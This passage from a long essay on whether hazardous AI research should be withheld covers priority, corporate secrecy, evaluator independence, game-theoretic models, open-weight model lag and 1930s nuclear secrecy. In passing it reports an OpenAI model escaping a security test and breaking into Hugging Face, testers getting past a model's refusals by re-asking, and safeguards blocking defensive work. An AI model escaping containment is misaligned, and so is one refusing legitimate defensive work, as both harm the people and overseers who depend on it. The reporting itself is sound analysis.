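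A common rule can reduce the conflict between safety and priority. A rival can overtake a team that waits six months on its own, but if every team has to wait six months from the day it submits a paper, the team that submits first still publishes first. Researchers have reason to fear a rule that delays them and not their competitors, such as one that binds only universities or a single country. Priority is therefore mainly a reason why voluntary restraint fails and why a binding rule should have wide coverage.

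Races to publish first are often shorter in AI, which makes the problem worse. AI researchers also depend less on journals and conferences, so a compromise about credit is harder to enforce.

### Ways to keep the credit and delay the release

Scientists have long used dated private records to prove that they were first. Charles Darwin had been working on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay in 1858 with much the same theory. Darwin's friends had both men's work presented together to a scientific society, and used an essay Darwin wrote in 1844 and a letter he wrote in 1857 to show that he had not taken the idea from Wallace. The French Academy of Sciences formalized this practice by accepting sealed envelopes, which it dated and stored unopened.

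A researcher can now do the same with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string. The researcher posts the string today and the paper after the review, and anyone can then check that they match.

A hash also reveals nothing about the subject, which matters because just knowing that something is possible can help a rival. Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in December 1947 and kept it secret for about seven months while it prepared patents. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built one if they had known it could be done. The inventors wanted to publish quickly to secure their priority, and a sealed deposit would have eased the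 conflict between priority and secrecy.

The hard part is getting other people to credit whoever deposited a result first. The Protein Data Bank already records when each unreleased structure was deposited, yet the team that releases first still tends to get more of the rewards. Conferences and prize committees could agree to use the deposit date, which would also give rivals less reason to rush a hazardous result into print. They have much less control over citations, because researchers cite the papers they can read.

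Deposits are also open to abuse. Someone could deposit a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that proved right. AI makes this easier. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts at once. A company that sealed its results instead of posting them could claim priority over much of a field whenever somebody else published. A registry would need to require complete results and probably limit how long a depositor could stay silent.

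Another remedy is to reduce the penalty for publishing second. Hill and Stein note that some journals now offer a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same finding. *PLOS Biology* set its period at six months in 2018. ICLR similarly tells reviewers not to mark a paper down for lacking comparisons with work that came out in the last few months before the deadline. A conference could extend that protection to authors who can show that they delayed publication for a safety review.

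None of these methods helps a researcher much if the result should stay secret for good. A trusted panel could read the work and certify its quality to employers, but it couldn't give the author a reputation among people who don't know what the work is. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent the Academy a sealed envelope containing new work on random motion. He died that June. When the Academy opened the envelope in 2000, mathematicians saw that he had anticipated part of a theory that Kiyosi Itô later developed independently. They credited Doeblin, but they had already been using Itô's version for half a century.

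## Companies already keep research secret, so why is that not a norm?

A researcher who holds back a result usually loses credit for it, but their employer may gain, because rivals can't copy a method they haven't seen. The leading AI companies have become much more secretive since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and showed how much such methods could be worth. The field therefore already withholds plenty of research, but little of it seems to be withheld because it is hazardous.

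### From open papers to embargoes

Semafor reports that the top companies had attracted academics partly by letting them publish, but after ChatGPT came out they began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. According to *The Washington Post*, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in February 2023 to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products.

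OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published the next month, described the model's test results but left out its size, hardware, training data, training method and the computing power used. OpenAI had told readers much more about GPT-2 in 2019, even while withholding its weights. It attributed the GPT-4 omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. OpenAI did publish a long account of the model's dangers, and said it planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

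Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, tightened its own rules later. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, drawing on interviews with seven current and former research scientists there, reported that the laboratory had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers (excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the laboratory barred some papers altogether.

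Some staff worried about their careers. One former researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was "a career killer". DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said the changes were meant to help researchers who were frustrated at spending time on work that the company would later block for strategic reasons, and that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would help a competitor most.

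### How little AI start-ups publish

In a 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, and colleagues measured how much newer companies publish. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author worked at the company, which usually means the company contributed substantially to the work.

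This left 2,077 papers, of which 1,389 had passed peer review. More than half of the companies had none, according to 许's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the study. The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

The main objection is that the study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told the newspaper that start-ups work too fast for peer review, which can take months or years. Ghosh thought it mattered less where a company published than whether it released enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them. The GPT-4 report would still fall short of that standard, but a start-up with no papers and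 a well-documented public model might meet it.

The sample also excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are publicly traded, and includes many firms that sell applications and may have no new methods to hide. The study is therefore good evidence that start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature, but weak evidence about how much they deliberately withhold.

Other researchers quoted in the report offered a commercial explanation. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that AI companies often gain little from disclosure, unlike drug companies, which can protect a published discovery with patents. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called the transformer paper a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid it for them.

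### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies also try to control what other people publish about them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

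The companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms still learning how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

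The agreements that followed gave evaluators more freedom than the companies had reportedly wanted. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms between OpenAI and one of its evaluators, Apollo Research. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

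Anthropic's work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows why such terms matter. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could veto or cut METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic cut nothing. METR later received much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

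The second review had far more cuts, but its team had also seen extensive data that a competitor would want, while the first team had read only an internal version of the risk report. An evaluator with deeper access learns more, so the company has more to remove. The extra cuts therefore don't show that Anthropic had become less open. METR could still share its main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

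### Danger and commercial value

A hazard-based norm and a trade-secrecy policy will sometimes withhold the same paper, but they use different criteria. Suppose a company's researchers make two discoveries. One reduces the cost of training a model by a third. The other is a cheap way to strip the safeguards from any model whose weights are public. If the company sells access to a closed model, it has a strong commercial reason to hide the first discovery and almost none to hide the second, which mainly embarrasses competitors. Someone worried about misuse would probably want to scrutinize the second more closely.

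The reports about DeepMind fit the commercial pattern. Research is not usually dangerous merely because it shows Gemini performing poorly or would help a competitor. The laboratory also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That decision could have been about hazard, but an employee told the *Financial Times* that the company feared the paper would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said that it gives affected companies time to fix them first.

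Even the length of the embargo makes more sense for commercial reasons than for safety. A lead over competitors may be worth little after six months, but instructions for making a weapon would still be dangerous. A fixed delay could allow time to repair a software flaw, but the right length would depend on how long the repair takes.

Companies also keep their criteria for secrecy mostly private. The public learned of DeepMind's embargo from staff who talked to a newspaper, so researchers elsewhere who wanted to follow the same rule would not know what counted as "strategic". OpenAI publicly explained the GPT-4 omissions but did not separate the details it withheld for safety from those it withheld for profit. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had published a list of the misuses it feared, which critics could dispute.

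Companies can enforce secrecy, unlike most voluntary norms. They can dismiss an employee who leaks a method, and American law lets them sue someone who steals a trade secret. But the same law lets a rival use a method that it discovers independently or reverse-engineers from a product. The owner can also publish the secret whenever it likes, however dangerous it is. Trade-secret law protects the company's interest in secrecy and gives no claim to outsiders who would be harmed by publication.

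Outsiders also have no formal way to challenge secrecy that they think is excessive, although public pressure sometimes works. In May 2024 DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but did not release the code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. Within days DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use, and it did so that November. The protest succeeded because the paper was public and the scientists knew what was missing, so the same approach cannot work for research that outsiders don't know about.

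The encryption results that companies withheld in 2026 are an exception, because the main reason seems to have been fear of misuse, but each company still set its own rule.

### Does secrecy make anyone safer?

The case for commercial secrecy is that its motive may not matter, because criminals can't read about a dangerous method that a company keeps private, even if the company does so to protect its profits. Companies also don't need the field to agree on what counts as hazardous before they keep research secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

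This argument seems strongest for model weights. A company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, and doing so also stops people from removing the safeguards and running the model themselves. The argument is weaker for training methods. Few criminals could afford to train a model like GPT-4 even with a complete description, so withholding the description mainly slows wealthy competitors. That may still be valuable to someone who thinks the race between those competitors is itself the danger.

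The protection also depends on how a company makes money. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for several years, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business. Commercial secrecy did not keep those weights private, and a company that now keeps its weights closed could decide to release them for similar reasons.

The case against secrecy is that it hides risks from people who could check them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document, and in early April 2025 it still called the document "forthcoming", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI published the equivalent for its Deep Research system weeks late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed a letter that August accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google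 said it had tested the model before release, but outsiders couldn't assess the tests without seeing them.

Anthropic's risk report is a subtler case. In the version it published in August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below twofold and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher than twofold. The public wording wasn't false, but it left out an uncertainty that bears on how soon the danger arrives. METR, which drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

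Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An inspector in a mature field can run a standard test and report a pass, but in AI other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what the test should be.

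The two cases conflict in Anthropic's cuts to the METR report. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, so keeping such information from rivals might reduce the danger. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead and hides much of the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether Anthropic itself is moving too fast. A trusted outside panel could in principle read everything and decide which details were hazardous. METR could read a great deal, but Anthropic decided what to cut.

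Companies published freely for most of the 2010s and the field didn't adopt a binding norm then, so secrecy can't be the original reason that AI lacks one. But secrecy probably makes a norm harder to introduce now. A company that already withholds whatever it likes would gain little from a common rule, and the rule might stop it from publishing something it wanted credit for. Pre-publication review would also require the company to show outsiders its unpublished work. Anthropic and OpenAI were wary of doing that even with evaluators they had chosen, so they would probably resist a review board chosen by someone else.

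## Does restraint achieve anything if rivals and other countries publish?

A company might want to withhold a hazardous result but doubt that this would help, since a rival could publish the same result a month later. This is a collective action problem because nobody can keep the result secret alone, even if everyone would prefer that it stay secret.

Suppose that 20 groups have each found a way for AI agents to shut down power stations, and that each group is 95% likely to withhold it. A single release would make the method public, so if the groups decide independently, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 5 groups the chance would be 77%, and with 50 groups only 8%. For 20 groups to have a 90% chance of keeping the secret, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to withhold it.

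Real groups don't decide independently, because they read the same guidance and worry about the same critics. If all 20 always decided alike, the secret would be as safe with 20 groups as with one. A shared norm could therefore help by leading the groups to the same decision, even if it didn't make anyone more cautious on average.

### Why the most optimistic group decides

Secrets can get out even if nobody is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine researchers who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. They call the general problem the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many actors can release something, so the most optimistic of them decides for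 all.

In their model, each person estimates how much good a release would do. The estimates are right on average, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, meaning the release would do harm, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about 50% for four people and 97% for 20. Because one person is enough to release the work, the outcome depends on the highest estimate rather than the average, where the errors tend to cancel out.

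Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies, the simplest of which is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But some disagreement often remains, and people may not know who else has the result. Telling others about the result could also spread the hazard.

Researchers can also correct for their own optimism, as sensible bidders do at auctions, where the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. A researcher would imagine that everyone else had decided against publishing, and ask whether the case for it still looked good. In one version of the model, four people should each publish only if they estimate the value at 1 or more, instead of anything above zero. The chance that at least one of them releases a harmful result then falls from 50% to about 9%, while a result that is as beneficial as the other is harmful still has a 94% chance of release.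 Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation in real life.

The last remedy is for each person to follow the group's decision even if they privately disagree. The group might follow an existing law or hold a majority vote. With five people, a vote reduces the chance of releasing the harmful result from 58% to 3%. Deferring to national law doesn't work for a field that spans many countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. This is a good reason to make a publication norm field-wide.

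The unilateralist's curse can also lead to too much restraint. If any one member of a review board could veto a paper, the most pessimistic member would decide, and the board would withhold too much. A majority vote avoids both this error and the opposite one of publishing too much.

One objection is that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards independence so well that it may not need more. The objection also seems weaker for hazardous methods than for official secrets. Ellsberg exposed what a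 government had reason to hide from its citizens. A publication norm could protect such disclosures while restricting instructions for an attack.

### When a pledge can work

Self-interest adds a different problem. Suppose laboratories A and B have the same hazardous result and must each decide whether to publish it. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs combine credit, money and how much each laboratory cares about the harm.

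**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A publishes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Assurance game**

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A publishes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, laboratory A does better by publishing, whether or not laboratory B publishes. A gets 4 points instead of 3 if B withholds, and 1 instead of 0 if B publishes. B is in the same position, so both publish and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if both had withheld. A pledge doesn't help, because each laboratory would break it to gain the extra point. A penalty of more than 1 point for publishing would help, because each laboratory would then do better by withholding.

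In the assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each laboratory prefers to withhold as long as the other does, and publishes only because it fears being left behind. With these payoffs, laboratory A should withhold if it is more than 50% confident that laboratory B will, so a pledge to withhold is enough if both believe it.

The more groups that must withhold their research, the harder it is to be confident that they all will. Suppose the payoffs stay the same but withholding succeeds only if 19 other groups also withhold. If each is 95% likely to do so, the chance that all 19 will is only 38%, so a group should publish even if it would gladly join a reliable agreement. Withholding becomes the better choice only if each of the others is at least 96.4% likely to withhold.

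Publication probably resembles an assurance game when a result is plainly dangerous and brings little profit. Few researchers would want to be known for publishing instructions for a weapon, but some would resent losing priority to somebody who did. Publication looks more like a prisoner's dilemma when the dangerous result is also celebrated or lucrative, such as a powerful model whose weights would attract customers. A laboratory that sees no hazard will simply publish. A pledge can hold among people who agree about the danger and still fail as soon as one capable group outside it disagrees, as happened in 1939 when a French team refused to stay silent about nuclear fission.

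### Racing and cooperation

The pressure to keep up can also make people careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams may skimp on safety to win. The paper isn't about publication, but a team could similarly skip a hazard review to publish first.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

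Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a chance ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop reducing safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or they stay at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

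With μ and the enmity e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. These figures depend entirely on the assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show why the number of competitors and their hostility both matter.

A more surprising result is that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a narrow lead has to take risks to keep it. Publishing research tells rivals how far a team has got and helps them catch up, so openness could make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

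The teams in that model can't negotiate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would help companies do so. All three then worked at OpenAI. In their account, a company should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is its confidence that the other company will cooperate. The letters a to d are its own payoffs: a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone breaks ranks, and d if neither cooperates. Anyone who wants cooperation can therefore try to raise p, a or b, or lower c or d. For publication, a sealed deposit that preserved a researcher's priority would raise b, and a penalty for publishing would lower c.

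Askell and colleagues are fairly hopeful, partly because companies deal with each other repeatedly. A company that breaks an agreement can expect others to retaliate later, which can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. The argument partly fits publication, since nobody can publish a paper in secret. But retaliation can't make a published result secret again, so it deters only people who care about the next agreement.

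Askell and colleagues give examples that mostly support rules with penalties. They suggest that regulators, courts and customers keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety by making unsafe products expensive. They also compare self-regulation in two US industries. The nuclear power industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

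Their argument assumes that companies would collectively prefer a safer outcome. This is plausible for an accident that would ruin the whole industry. It is less obvious for a paper that helps fraudsters, because most of the victims would be people outside the industry and the companies might gain little from agreeing to withhold it.

### How long does withholding delay rivals?

The claim that restraint is futile is partly factual and can be tested against past delays. In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed Gokaslan, also report the complaint that OpenAI had waited several months, while researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month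 before publishing.

The students showed that skilled outsiders could rebuild the model, but not that fraudsters would have done so. They also ended the delay for everyone by releasing their copy. They could have made the same point by publishing test results and keeping the weights private.

The delay was shorter for OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with its weights and a paper describing how it worked. That was a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full version of o1. Epoch AI put R1's cost at about one-thirtieth of o1's.

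Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months:

- In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its index of general capability.
- In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
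- In October Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Tests that developers can see in advance may make open models look better than they are. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and had grown since.

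Closed laboratories withhold their weights and many of their methods. If they posted their weights on the day of release, the lag would be zero, so these figures are a rough measure of what withholding achieves. Secrecy doesn't stop competitors, but it delays wide access to each new model by roughly half a year.

### What a few months can buy

A delay is useful if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Those tools may also be cheaper. A long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused shorter tasks, but the testers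 overcame this by asking again.

The lag also recurs with each new generation of models. If it stays at six months, defenders always have access to systems six months ahead of the ones anyone can download and modify, which is a more lasting benefit than a single six-month delay.

How much restraint helps depends on how quickly people can act. Even a quick software fix has to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The developers had already published the fixes, so anyone could compare them with the old code to find the flaws. The attacks covered six releases and cost about $1,000 each. A six-month head start could help a company find such flaws, but the company would also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and users installing it.

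Some defenders need longer than the six-month lag. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A new vaccine or a change in how banks identify customers may also take more than six months.

Restricting models can hurt defenders too. When an OpenAI model escaped from a security test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American commercial models. Their safeguards blocked some of the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. The episode is a good argument for giving defenders special access to closed models, but a weaker one for giving everyone the weights, since attackers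 would get the same help.

### Openness in China and distrust on both sides

Many people in America who call restraint futile are thinking of China. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

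Under a joint rule against releasing powerful weights, Chinese companies would lose much of what makes their models attractive abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic would give up very little because they sell access to closed models. The assurance game above assumes that both players gain from joint restraint, but a Chinese laboratory could reasonably doubt that it would gain.

Each government also has reasons to distrust the other's motives. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Shortly before a Chinese technology summit that month, the American government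 ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

American talk of safety can look to Beijing like an attempt to stay ahead. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Pakistan, a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation, warned the UN Security Council in September against using safety as an excuse to deny countries technology. Roytburg took this as a criticism of American chip controls. The testing regime American companies favour would also be easiest for a few rich companies to meet. Those companies keep so much research secret for profit that outsiders can't easily tell when they are withholding something for safety.

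China has since drafted export controls on some AI technologies, so its position isn't simply one of openness. Not all American companies think competition prevents them from slowing down, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that the company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it can't stop. But it is easier for a company to slow down on its own if it expects to keep its lead.

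The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. After a summit that week, the White House announced that the talks would continue, with the next meeting by November, and that the two sides would have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

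In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. None of the announced terms limits what researchers or companies may publish. The two governments could perhaps use the incident channel to warn each other that a dangerous model was about to become public, but neither has said that it would.

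### Asking what the whole field should do

Shevlane and Dafoe would set aside the argument that "others will publish anyway" and ask what the whole field should do. Even on its own terms, that argument is often weaker than it sounds. In the example of 20 groups that are each 95% likely to hold back, a group that publishes because it assumes another will has a 38% chance of being the only one to publish, and so of causing a release that would not otherwise have happened.

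Still, ignoring rivals completely seems too strict for a researcher acting alone. If another team's paper is certain to appear tomorrow, a researcher who withholds loses credit and protects people for only a day. Researchers are seldom that certain, though, and those who want to publish have a motive to exaggerate how close their rivals are. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better suited to people writing a common rule, because a rule can change what rivals do. A rule for one country, or for companies alone, would affect fewer rivals, so the people writing it would still have to consider who might publish outside it.

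### Plan A and total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for the forecast *AI 2027*, has proposed almost the opposite of secrecy. In *Plan A*, published in July 2026, it recommends that the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. The main mechanism is "total research transparency". Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. If one side disliked the other's research, they would discuss it and might agree to ban it. Model weights would stay secured, even from the researchers.

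Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is enthusiastic about total transparency but doubts that it will happen. Cotra works at METR and had just helped produce a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI systems. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance, so they were unlikely to discover dangers they hadn't already thought of. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the full evidence. With total transparency, outside scientists could look at everything and talk to anyone. Checking whether a company was following a rule would be almost trivial, and researchers at rival companies would have the knowledge and motive to catch a breach.

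With total transparency, companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects a more limited system in which outside auditors inspect the companies, but warns that anything less than total transparency makes it harder to know whether powerful AI systems can be trusted.

Transparency could solve the confidence problem in the assurance game by letting each side see whether the other was keeping its word. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, teams that know more about one another take greater risks, so opening the laboratories before both countries had accepted limits could intensify the race.

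Plan A is also mainly meant to address the danger that governments and companies will race to build AI systems they can't control, and sharing research helps them watch one another. Most publication norms address a different danger, which is that someone will misuse the research. Sharing makes that danger worse, because a criminal could use a published method to attack power stations. Cotra mentions that the plan would protect the weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information. Hazardous results might fit into that exception, but the two countries would first have to agree on which results are hazardous.

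## How did nuclear physics come to restrict publication?

In 1939 nuclear physicists also had to worry that rivals would publish whatever they withheld. They tried and failed to agree on secrecy that spring. American physicists succeeded the following year with a voluntary scheme, and in 1946 Congress passed a secrecy law with criminal penalties.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, began thinking about nuclear explosives in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew how to make one. He patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists were unenthusiastic, and reasonably so, since the reactions Szilard then had in mind did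 not work.

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons to cause two more, the number of fissions would double at every step. After 80 doublings, a single step would split about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The number of neutrons released per fission was therefore the most important result to keep secret.

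Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a 10% chance. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means people may die. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean preparing for it.

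On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris and mentioned that he was working on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks. In mid-March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, wanted to delay publication, and Fermi agreed to go along with the majority although he thought they were wrong. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deference, but it failed here because the majority in America had no authority over the physicists in Paris.

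At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled the French with a full plan. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual to establish priority, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it would work.

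The French refused in early April. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed their reasons from letters and interviews:

- They thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.
- Joliot-Curie believed in open science and had little sympathy with secrecy.
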